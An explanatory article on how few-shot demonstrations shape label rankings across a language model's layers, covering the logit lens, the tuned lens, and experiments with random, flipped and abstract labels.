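# How few-shot examples change the ranking of labels across a language model's layers

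## In-context classification and the two-stage claim

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and one unsolved case, and the model's continuation serves as the answer. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to the GPT-3 paper of 2020, which proposed it as an alternative to further training on the task.

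Much of the research on how this works inside a model uses classification, where the answer is one of a few fixed labels. A short sentiment prompt will do as an example:

```
The film dragged from start to finish -> negative
I laughed until my sides hurt -> positive
Nobody in the cast can act -> negative
A warm, clever story with a perfect ending ->
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, an input with its label. The last line holds the query, an input without a label. The label set is "positive" and "negative". The final arrow is the answer position, where the model predicts the next token.

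One account of how a model gets from this prompt to "positive" is that shallow layers store what the task and its labels mean and deeper layers select one label. This account combines several claims, each of which can be true or false independently.

### From the prompt to a score for every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the blogger nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in the prompt, with 1,600 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position. A position's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

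Layers revise by adding. At position $i$, layer $l$ computes

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_k a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a_{i,k}^{l}$ is the output of the $k$-th attention head and $m_i^{l}$ the output of the feed-forward block. The hidden state is thus a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this sum as a communication channel between layers: what one layer writes stays available to all later ones, unless some layer writes a vector that cancels it.

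Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a value vector from the hidden state at each position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at the receiving position. To get the weights, the head computes a "query vector" at the receiving position (unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt) and a "key vector" at each position it can read from. It then converts the dot products of the query vector with the key vectors into weights that sum to one.

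In these models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The token "negative" on the first line can draw on the words about the dragging film but not on the query, which comes later, so its hidden state is the same whatever review is on the last line. A demonstration's label token can therefore hold information that helps the model answer, but it can't hold the answer itself, because that depends on the query.

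The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) writes the block's output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_j m_j v_j$, where only the weights $m_j$ depend on the current hidden state. Each term raises the score of every token whose output vector has a positive dot product with $m_j v_j$ and lowers the score of every token for which that product is negative.

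After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the answer position, which brings it to a standard scale, and takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of each vocabulary token. The result is the token's score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At this point "positive" competes with "negative", but also with "the", "great" and a line break. Many evaluations disregard the wider competition. Min and colleagues take as the prediction the most probable member of the label set $\mathcal{C}$,

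$$\arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x),$$

and by that rule a model can be right even when its top-scoring next token is not a label at all.

### What a label's rank records

Since all layers add to the same sum, one can apply the final scoring step to a hidden state from the middle of the model. nostalgebraist called this the logit lens. For the hidden state $h_l$ at the answer position after layer $l$, the score of token $v$ is

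$$s_l(v) = u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_l),$$

with $u_v$ the token's unembedding vector. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, spell out the assumption behind it, which is that the remaining layers would add nothing. They do add something, so the reading is approximate and can mislead, above all in early layers.

The rank of a label $y$ at layer $l$ is one more than the number of tokens that outscore it:

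$$\mathrm{rank}_l(y) = 1 + \left|\{v \in V : s_l(v) > s_l(y)\}\right|.$$

If $V$ is the whole vocabulary, the rank runs from 1 for the highest score to $|V|$ for the lowest, as it also does in *Encoded but Unused* (2026). If $V$ is only the label set, the rank is within that set, so with two labels it is 1 or 2. In their work on family-relation puzzles, Curth and colleagues check separately at each layer whether the right relation outscores the rest of the vocabulary and whether it outscores the other thirteen relations that count as valid answers.

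Ranks are relative, so a word can move up even if its own score doesn't rise. In an illustration from Geva and colleagues, a feed-forward update changes the order from cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear to dog, cat, goat, horse, cow, bear. "Dog" moves from rank 3 to rank 1 and "cow" from 1 to 5. "Goat" and "horse" each move up one place, although their scores may not have risen.

For a classification prompt, two changes in rank matter: all the labels can rise past tokens that are not labels, or one label can overtake another. The following ranks are invented, for a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that processes the prompt above.

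| Layer (of 32) | Rank of "positive" | Rank of "negative" | Ahead within the label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,300 | "positive" |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | "negative" |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | "positive" |

Between layers 10 and 20, each label rises about four thousand places in the ranking. The query is a favourable review, so "positive" should rank above the other label, but at layer 20 it ranks below it. By layer 30 the labels have climbed a few more places and swapped order. A plot of "positive" alone would show its rank improving steadily, from 4,000 to 12 to 1, but would not show that the labels were in the wrong order at layer 20.

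The correct order of the labels at layer 10 is weak evidence, because a bias towards the word "positive" might put it first at that layer on every prompt. Testing whether the order depends on the review requires queries with both positive and negative reviews.

With two labels, the scores can be separated exactly into a shared part and a difference. Let $c$ be the mean of the two scores and $d$ the score of "positive" minus that of "negative", so the scores are $c + d/2$ and $c - d/2$. If a layer adds a vector $\Delta$ to the hidden state, then, ignoring normalisation, $c$ changes by $\tfrac{1}{2}(u_{+} + u_{-}) \cdot \Delta$ and $d$ changes by $(u_{+} - u_{-}) \cdot \Delta$, where $u_{+}$ and $u_{-}$ are the unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative". Increasing $c$ raises both labels relative to the rest of the vocabulary without changing their order, which only a change in $d$ can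 reverse. Because a single vector can change both $c$ and $d$, the claim that promoting the labels and choosing between them happen in different layers or different parts of the model has to be tested empirically.

The difference $d$ also shows how strongly the model favours one label over the other, which ranks do not. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. When each label is a single token, the margin equals the difference in scores, because the softmax divides both exponentiated scores by the same total. At a margin of 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other. At a margin of 0.02, the two are almost equally probable, but the labels could be ranked 1 and 2 in both cases.

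### The two-stage claim, taken apart

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) put forward an early version of the claim in *Label Words are Anchors*. They hypothesise that the demonstrations' label words gather information from the demonstrations in shallow layers, and that the model extracts this information in deep layers to form its prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) give a version in terms of ranks in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They argue that, on tasks with fixed answer options, the model first moves the valid options to the top of the ranking and then chooses one of them in later layers.

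A test of the general claim needs at least four statements:

1. Task meaning is present in shallow layers.
2. The demonstrations raise the label set before they separate its members.
3. The choice between labels comes late.
4. Each stage causes the output.

"Task meaning" needs a definition. The starting vector of "negative" already carries the word's ordinary sense, so finding that sense there reveals nothing about the prompt. Information that only the demonstrations can supply would be more telling, for instance that this particular "negative" followed a complaint. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) instead looks for a word that names the task, testing whether the label token "Berlin" brings up "capital" in a prompt that pairs Germany with Berlin. Such a word is not itself a label, so "sentiment" could score highly in the prompt above while the ranks of "positive" and "negative" stayed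 the same.

The claim about the label set describes an effect of the demonstrations, so testing it requires a comparison with the same query alone. It also requires a threshold for when the set has risen, and the choice of threshold partly determines how cleanly the two stages separate. Gupta and colleagues place the transition at the earliest layer where the valid options fill all the top ranks (the top two for a two-label task). In the invented example, the labels meet that standard at layer 30 but not at layer 20. A looser standard, such as both labels in the top twenty, would put the rise at layer 20 or earlier and leave a stretch of layers where the labels have risen but are still in the wrong order.

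In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue for two different stages. They argue that in early layers the hidden states of queries from different classes become separable, meaning that some direction in the vector space divides them, and that later layers align this direction with the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors. If this is right, the model can distinguish a favourable review from a hostile one well before any label's rank reflects it, and the late stage converts that existing distinction into label scores. A late change in the ranking would then not prove that the model computes the distinction late.

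The papers also use words for depth differently. In their tests, Wang and colleagues use "shallow" for the first 5 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, whereas the early stage in Gupta and colleagues can cover the first half of a model.

Ranks alone cannot establish the causal statement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens is correlational. It projects a hidden state onto the vocabulary but doesn't test what role the decoded tokens play in the computation. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. Causal evidence requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures how much the output changes.

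### Stored at one position, chosen at another

In the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, storing and choosing happen at different token positions, although the phrase "shallow layers store, deep layers choose" suggests a single one. The shallow layers store information at the demonstrations' label tokens, the three words after the first three arrows, and the deep layers choose a label at the answer position. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes a similar division of labour, in which deep attention heads compare the answer position with the label positions and copy more from the labels that match better.

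Neither the claim about label tokens nor the claim about ranks at the answer position implies the other. Label tokens might gather information early, and late heads might then copy only the label that fits the query. Gao and Gao propose roughly this mechanism, in which each label token holds the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it, and heads at the answer position pick out the tokens whose class matches the query's. The right label could then rise alone, without any layer at which all the labels rank near the top and none is clearly ahead. Conversely, "positive" and "negative" might rise together at the answer position merely because one or the other has followed every earlier arrow. The ranks would then show the whole set rising first even if the label tokens held no information about the reviews.

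### Task recognition and task learning

A correct choice within the label set can also come from two sources. Task recognition is inferring from the demonstrations which task or label set is in play, without using the pairing of inputs with labels. Task learning is using that pairing to decide which label fits the query. The terms come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, who define recognition formally. When recognition alone is at work,

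$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{K}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}),$$

so the prediction stays the same if one breaks up the pairs and supplies the inputs and the labels as separate collections. This is why experimenters scramble the demonstrations' labels.

Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition includes applying what the model absorbed in training. A model that ignored how the examples pair texts with labels could still label the warm, clever story "positive", because training has already linked praise with that word. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which recognition only identifies the set of candidate labels. Under this narrower definition, recognition corresponds closely to raising the label set in the ranking, and choosing a label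 within it is task learning. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, recognition can also order the labels within the set, so a correct order doesn't prove task learning. Labels without a relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", remove the ambiguity, because only the pairs show which label goes with praise.

If task recognition is enough, in-context learning does little more than use the demonstrations to select a skill the model already learned in training. If task learning occurs, the model derives a labelling rule from the demonstrations in a single pass through its layers, so it can learn a rule from the prompt that it didn't learn in training.

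Pan and colleagues leave the boundary somewhat open. A model might handle the labels "foo" and "bar" by mapping the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from training, and they allow that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

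## What changing the prompt's labels does to the output

Experimenters can test what information a model uses from its demonstrations by changing the labels and comparing the answers. If they draw each label at random, it carries no information about its review. If they flip every label, the labels still follow a consistent rule, but the rule contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. They can also replace "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", which keeps the rule consistent but uses labels whose ordinary meaning has nothing to do with sentiment.

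### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested random labels on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each in two modes. In direct mode, the model scores each label given the input. In channel mode, it scores the input given each label and picks the label that makes the input most probable. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most of the gain over a prompt without demonstrations therefore remained.

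Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups. When the demonstrations contained only inputs or only labels, instead of pairs, the models performed about as well as they did without demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly convey the label set, the kind of text and the format, and that the link between praise and "positive" comes from pre-training.

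Some effects are larger than the averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. Several models in direct mode barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much there.

Min and colleagues scored the labels only against each other, so raising the scores of "positive" and "negative" by the same amount could not change their results. Any effect of the randomly labelled demonstrations must therefore have come from changing the order of the labels on some queries. The demonstrations might have identified the task, with associations from training then ordering the labels. They might also have corrected a general bias, such as a tendency to rank "positive" first on every query.

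### How wrong labels can identify the right task

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues offered an explanation of the first kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022). As Pan and colleagues summarise it, the model learned all the relevant concepts in pre-training and uses the demonstrations as evidence about which one applies. If $\theta$ is a task, $D$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query, then

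$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, x)\; p(\theta \mid D, x).$$

Each task assigns its own probabilities to the possible answers. The prediction is the average of these, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt.

Suppose there are only two possible tasks, sentiment and film genre, which are equally probable at the start. Under the sentiment task, the word after a review is the label that matches its sentiment with probability 0.85, the opposite label with probability 0.10, and some other word with probability 0.05. Under the genre task, the usual answers are words like "comedy", while "positive" and "negative" each have probability 0.01.

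If four demonstrations have random labels and two happen to be right, the sentiment task gives these labels a probability of $0.85^2 \times 0.10^2 \approx 0.0072$, and the genre task gives them $0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$. Sentiment is then about 720,000 times as probable as genre. That factor would be about 52 million with four correct labels and 10,000 with four wrong ones. In all three cases the weight on sentiment is close to 1, so the warm, clever story gets "positive" with a probability of about 0.85.

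Flipped labels could never reverse the answer with only these two tasks, but they can if the model also gives some weight to a reversed sentiment task, in which praise goes with "negative". Suppose the odds of the reversed task against ordinary sentiment start at 1 to 10,000. Random labels that are half right leave those odds unchanged, while each flipped demonstration multiplies them by 0.85/0.10, or 8.5. After four flipped demonstrations, the reversed task has about a third of the weight, and "positive" still leads by 0.59 to 0.36. After eight, the reversed task has most of the weight, and the probability of "positive" is down to 0.10. A model can therefore keep its answer when labels are random but reverse it after enough flipped demonstrations.

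*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites evidence against the account as a literal description: Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that in-context learning violates Bayesian consistency. However, the example doesn't require exact Bayesian inference, only that the label words are much stronger evidence about the task than the correctness of each pair.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

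Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the demonstrations' labels on six datasets in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test queries per dataset. They did not flip the test labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score 0%, and a score below 50% meant it followed the rule more often than not. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers. For OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, accuracy fell only to chance level.

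The same group replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This reduced accuracy only a little in large models but much more in small ones. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored close to chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to follow a flipped rule and the ability to learn a rule for meaningless labels both emerge as models get larger.

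A model can learn to use foo/bar labels without following flipped ones, though. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the mid-sized text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher at following the foo/bar rule than the flipped one, so it could evidently use the example pairs when the label words had no competing meaning. A model that keeps answering "positive" to praise under flipped labels may therefore have picked up the rule from the demonstrations but not used it to choose its answer. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, widened this gap. It improved PaLM's results with foo/bar labels, but under flipped labels the tuned versions' accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, whereas the untuned versions' accuracy fell as low as 31%.

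Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, using the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families and 8 to 32 demonstrations. The abstract labels were digits, letters or symbols. The researchers drew a new assignment of these labels to classes for each prompt, because models associate even "0" with "negative" after pre-training. They also removed any wording that described the task.

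With random natural labels, which allow only task recognition, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models got larger and prompts included more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. Accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations when the labels were abstract, which requires task learning. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models were more accurate with abstract labels than with random natural ones. OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 needed only 16 demonstrations with abstract labels to match their results with correct natural labels.

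These results narrow the conclusion of Min and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on models of at most 13 billion parameters. The gap in performance between correct and random labels is small for such models and widens with scale, because correct labels become more useful while random ones do not. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports consistent results for LLaMA and Falcon models, whose predictions usually became significantly worse with flipped labels in cases where they beat guessing with the default labels. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with weaker in-context learning.

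### Flipped labels in newer, smaller models

Krishna Kumar repeated the flipping test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight tasks, using 1 to 8 demonstrations. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of label words, because its "semantic override rate" was zero in every condition. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. The flip changes every label to a different one, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model.

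In Krishna Kumar's tests, however, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (the one without instruction tuning) scored 91.9% on SST-2 with eight correct demonstrations and 37.4% with eight flipped ones. The task has two labels and Krishna Kumar dropped answers that named neither, so the model gave the flipped label on 62.6% of the remaining queries. It did so with a quarter as many demonstrations as Wei and colleagues used for two classes, even though the prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG. The number of parameters alone evidently does not set the threshold. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, accuracy on the same test rose from 66.9% at 1 billion parameters to 81.6% at 4 billion, then fell to 63.0% at 12 billion.

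In tasks with more than two labels, we can distinguish a model that follows the new rule from one that is confused. For these tasks, Krishna Kumar replaced each label with the next one in a cycle, so "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. The table gives the answers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B after eight such demonstrations. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

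| Task (number of labels) | True label | Label under the shifted rule | Any other label | Shifted-rule share if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, inference (3) | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% | 20.6% |
| SNLI, inference (3) | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% | 23.1% |
| AG News, topic (4) | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 18.7% |

On SNLI and AG News, the wrong answers matched the demonstrated label only slightly more often than if they had been spread evenly. The demonstrations disrupted the usual answers without getting the model to follow the new rule. On MNLI, they shifted answers modestly towards the rule. Eight demonstrations give a four-label task only about two per class, so prompts with more demonstrations might work better.

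One result in the same tables may show why wrong labels can help. On QQP, where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 40.6% without demonstrations, which is below chance. Eight demonstrations raised that to 78.4% with correct labels and to 71.6% with every label flipped. The flipped pairs cannot have taught it the correct rule. The model probably gave one answer too often without demonstrations, and any demonstrations reduced that bias, though Krishna Kumar doesn't report how often it gave each answer.

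### The head start that label words give

Abstract and natural labels also differ before the model sees any demonstrations. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025) studied this in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning* by generating label sets that ranged from meaningless to apt. They searched the vocabulary for the words that made the correct class most probable on a small set of labelled sentences, changing one class's word at a time until no change raised that probability. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, searching with 10 sentences produced "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy" as names for three emotions, while searching with 70 produced "fear", "angry" and "happy".

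Each label set was then tested with 0 to 40 demonstrations on Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. With three classes, accuracy without demonstrations ranged from 33% (chance) to 87%. Demonstrations added between 0 and 25 percentage points, and the label sets mostly kept the same order by accuracy. Sets that started between 40% and 60% gained the most. Apt labels had little room to improve, and very poor ones often stayed near their starting accuracy.

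Marinescu and colleagues model the prediction as a product of what the label word brings from training and what the demonstrations add. In terms of the margin between the correct label $a$ and a rival $b$,

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x, D)}{p(b \mid x, D)} = \log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} + \log\frac{q(a \mid x, D)}{q(b \mid x, D)},$$

where $q$ is the contribution of the demonstrations. They hypothesise that $q$ is about the same whichever words serve as labels. This gives another reading of Pan and colleagues' result for small models, where abstract labels did worse than random natural ones. The small models may have learned from the abstract pairs but started too far behind for the gain to show.

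The stable order of the label sets supports the idea of a head start. It is harder to defend the claim that the head start is independent of the gain from demonstrations, because that gain varied with the label set. The ceiling on accuracy explains some of that variation, but not why the worst sets gained so little. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that with labels like "cloudy" the model must first work out what the task is. If so, the label words affect how much the model can learn from the pairs, as well as where it starts. The evidence comes from one synthetic sentiment dataset, so the results may differ on other tasks.

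### Naming a valid label and choosing the right one

The scoring method can determine whether demonstrations appear to help. Suppose that, without demonstrations, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.04 after the warm review, "negative" 0.01 and a full stop 0.30. With demonstrations, "positive" rises to 0.72 and "negative" to 0.18. "Positive" is four times as probable as "negative" in both cases, so the log-probability margin between them stays at 1.39 nats. If the experimenter scores the model's top choice from the whole vocabulary, the answer goes from wrong to right, because "positive" overtakes the full stop. Accuracy doesn't change if the experimenter compares only the two labels, since "positive" was already ahead of "negative" without demonstrations.

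Dropping invalid answers, as Krishna Kumar did, also hides part of this effect. Without demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 76.0% on AG News, counting only the 87.1% of answers that named a valid topic. Counting the rest as errors would lower the score to 66.2%. The reported gain from eight correct demonstrations is 9.6 points. If the demonstrations eliminated invalid answers, the gain would be 19.4 points with invalid answers counted as errors.

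Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured these effects separately. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, five demonstrations on nine classification datasets. They sorted each answer, with and without demonstrations, by whether it fell outside the label set, expressed a valid label in a form that the scoring script missed, or named a valid label in a recognised form. Only recognised answers could count as correct. For $N$ queries, the gains due to the label set and to discrimination are

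$$\text{label set} = \frac{n^{\text{out}\to\text{in}}_{\text{right}} - n^{\text{in}\to\text{out}}_{\text{right}}}{N}, \qquad \text{discrimination} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}.$$

The label-set term is the number of correct answers the model gained by moving into the label set, minus the number it lost by moving out. Another term makes the same calculation for recognised and unrecognised wording. The discrimination term compares only queries to which the model gave a recognised answer both times.

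The label set and the format contributed positively for every model and task. On AG News and the question-type dataset TREC, which have four and six labels, the label set contributed more than format and discrimination combined. Discrimination was inconsistent, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model, because the demonstrations made about as many correct answers wrong as they corrected. When Long and colleagues put wrong labels into the demonstrations, discrimination fell, but the models' answers still moved into the label set as often as with correct labels. An instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as demonstrations.

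The decomposition somewhat understates how much of the gain comes from choosing the correct label. Suppose a model answers "neutral" to 20 of 100 reviews, and with demonstrations it gives all 20 one of the two valid labels, 15 of them correctly. The decomposition attributes all 15 points to the label set. Guessing between the two labels would have gotten about 10 right, so about 5 of the points reflect an ability to tell praise from complaint, whether the demonstrations supplied it or the model already had it.

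Long and colleagues suggest that this control over valid answers explains why wrong labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. But Min and colleagues counted only valid labels as predictions, so learning to name a valid label did not improve their models' scores.

Discrimination rose markedly when Long and colleagues retrieved the examples most similar to the query, and the models' answers tended to match the labels of those examples. When all the retrieved examples came from one class, however, the models were less likely to answer with a valid label, presumably because the prompt no longer showed the whole label set.

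### What the answers leave open

A model's answers can show that it used the label set or the pairs, but not which it used first. Two 32-layer models could both end with 0.72 for "positive" and 0.18 for "negative", and respond identically to random, flipped and foo/bar labels. In one, both labels might reach the top of the ranking by layer 15 and separate at layer 25. In the other, "positive" might move ahead at layer 12 and "negative" rise later. Only the first model would fit the two-stage claim.

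The Bayesian formula also doesn't specify when each computation happens across the layers, although its two factors look like two stages. The model could form the weights on the tasks early, at the demonstrations' label tokens, or late, at the answer position, and the average would be the same. Only layer-by-layer tracing can show how the model reached a wrong answer under flipped labels. It may have ranked the labels by the flipped rule from the start, or it may have ranked the true label first in the middle layers and changed that order near the end.

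## Reading a label's rank at each layer

The logit lens can rank the labels at every layer in a single run of the model. The ranking depends on which position and tokens the researcher scores, and it can be badly wrong in early layers.

### The logit lens as a procedure

For the film-review prompt, a researcher would save the hidden state at the answer position after every layer. They would then use each hidden state to score and sort the vocabulary, and record both labels' ranks and the margin.

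The choice of position matters because a model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt. At the final arrow, the lens ranks candidates for the missing label, but at the word "negative" on the first line, it ranks candidates for the token that follows, probably a line break. A poor rank for "negative" there is therefore not evidence that the model no longer represents the label.

Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "positive" with and without a leading space, and more for capitalised forms. In the film-review prompt, a space follows each arrow, so a model with such a tokenizer would produce the version with the space. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the answer letters include a leading space for some of its models. Scoring the wrong version could give a poor rank to a label the model is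 about to produce.

Multi-token labels are harder to rank. If a tokenizer splits "unfavourable" into "un" and "favourable", the ranking at the answer position covers only "un", which could also begin "unclear". To rank "favourable", a researcher has to add "un" to the prompt and take another reading at the next position. The depths at which the tokens emerge aren't comparable either. When Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model, on facts with three-token answers, the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Most studies avoid these problems by using single-token labels.

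The researcher also has to follow every label. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* track only the token ranked first in the model's final output, so every curve ends at rank 1.

Ranks distort the size of a change as well. Suppose the scores of 50,000 tokens follow a normal distribution. A label that climbs from the average to one standard deviation above it moves from rank 25,000 to about 7,900. The same climb from three to four standard deviations moves it from about rank 68 to rank 2 or 3. On a plot with a linear rank axis, nearly all the progress appears to come while the label is still far from the top. Raw scores can also mislead. In one 32-layer model that Wiegreffe and colleagues examined, layer 31 raised the scores of all tokens without changing any probabilities.

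### Why a poor early rank proves little

The logit lens leaves out the updates that later layers would add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that these updates may be far from zero on average. If the later layers lower the score of "positive" by 3 on every prompt and leave "negative" unchanged, the lens will give "positive" too high a score on every prompt. On a hostile review, it may then rank "positive" above "negative" even though the model's final output will rank them correctly.

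To measure this kind of bias, they compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average probability that the model's output gives it. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Layers may also represent the same information along different directions. *interpreting GPT* describes the extreme case of each layer rotating the hidden state. All the information would survive, but the unembedding vectors would no longer line up with the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues found a similar but gradual drift in Pythia 12B, where the correlations between the entries of the hidden state change with depth. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers.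 At the answer position of the film-review prompt, that token would be the arrow. "Positive" could rank 20,000th in such a layer even if the hidden state already determined the answer.

### A learned map for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues propose as a correction, transforms the hidden state before scoring it:

$$s_l = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the unembedding vectors of all the tokens. The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_l$ maps the directions used at layer $l$ to those used at the final layer. Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$. Training adjusts them on ordinary text, without changing the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct answer,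 training doesn't push the map to learn facts that the model lacks.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) compared the two lenses in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text. The table shows how often the top-ranked token was the actual next token.

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% |
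| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layers 0 to 4, the logit lens finds the next token less than half as often as the tuned lens does. Yet accuracy climbs fastest at layers 7 to 9 under both, so in this model the tuned lens's correction affects how high accuracy is more than where it rises. Balogh also reports that 53% of the tokens never reached rank 1 under the tuned lens. The other 47% did, but only 39% of all tokens held rank 1 at the final layer, so about 8% reached it and then lost it.

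The tuned lens can also show a prediction too early. Suppose that a direction in the hidden state separates praise from complaint after layer 12, and that layer 25 converts this difference into a higher score for "positive". The tuned lens's learned matrix could do this conversion itself and rank "positive" first from layer 12 onwards, whereas the logit lens would show the change only at layer 25. Running both lenses would therefore help test the account of Yang, Cho and colleagues, in which the classes become separable early and line up with the label vectors later.

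Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output in this way when a model works through intermediate steps that it doesn't write down. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned map with

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

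where $t$ is a position and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The matrix gives the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final states, over 1,000 prompts. It therefore reflects what later layers do with a direction, not merely what correlates with the output. In one test they told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The top tokens moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before the last layers switched to the next piece of the sentence.

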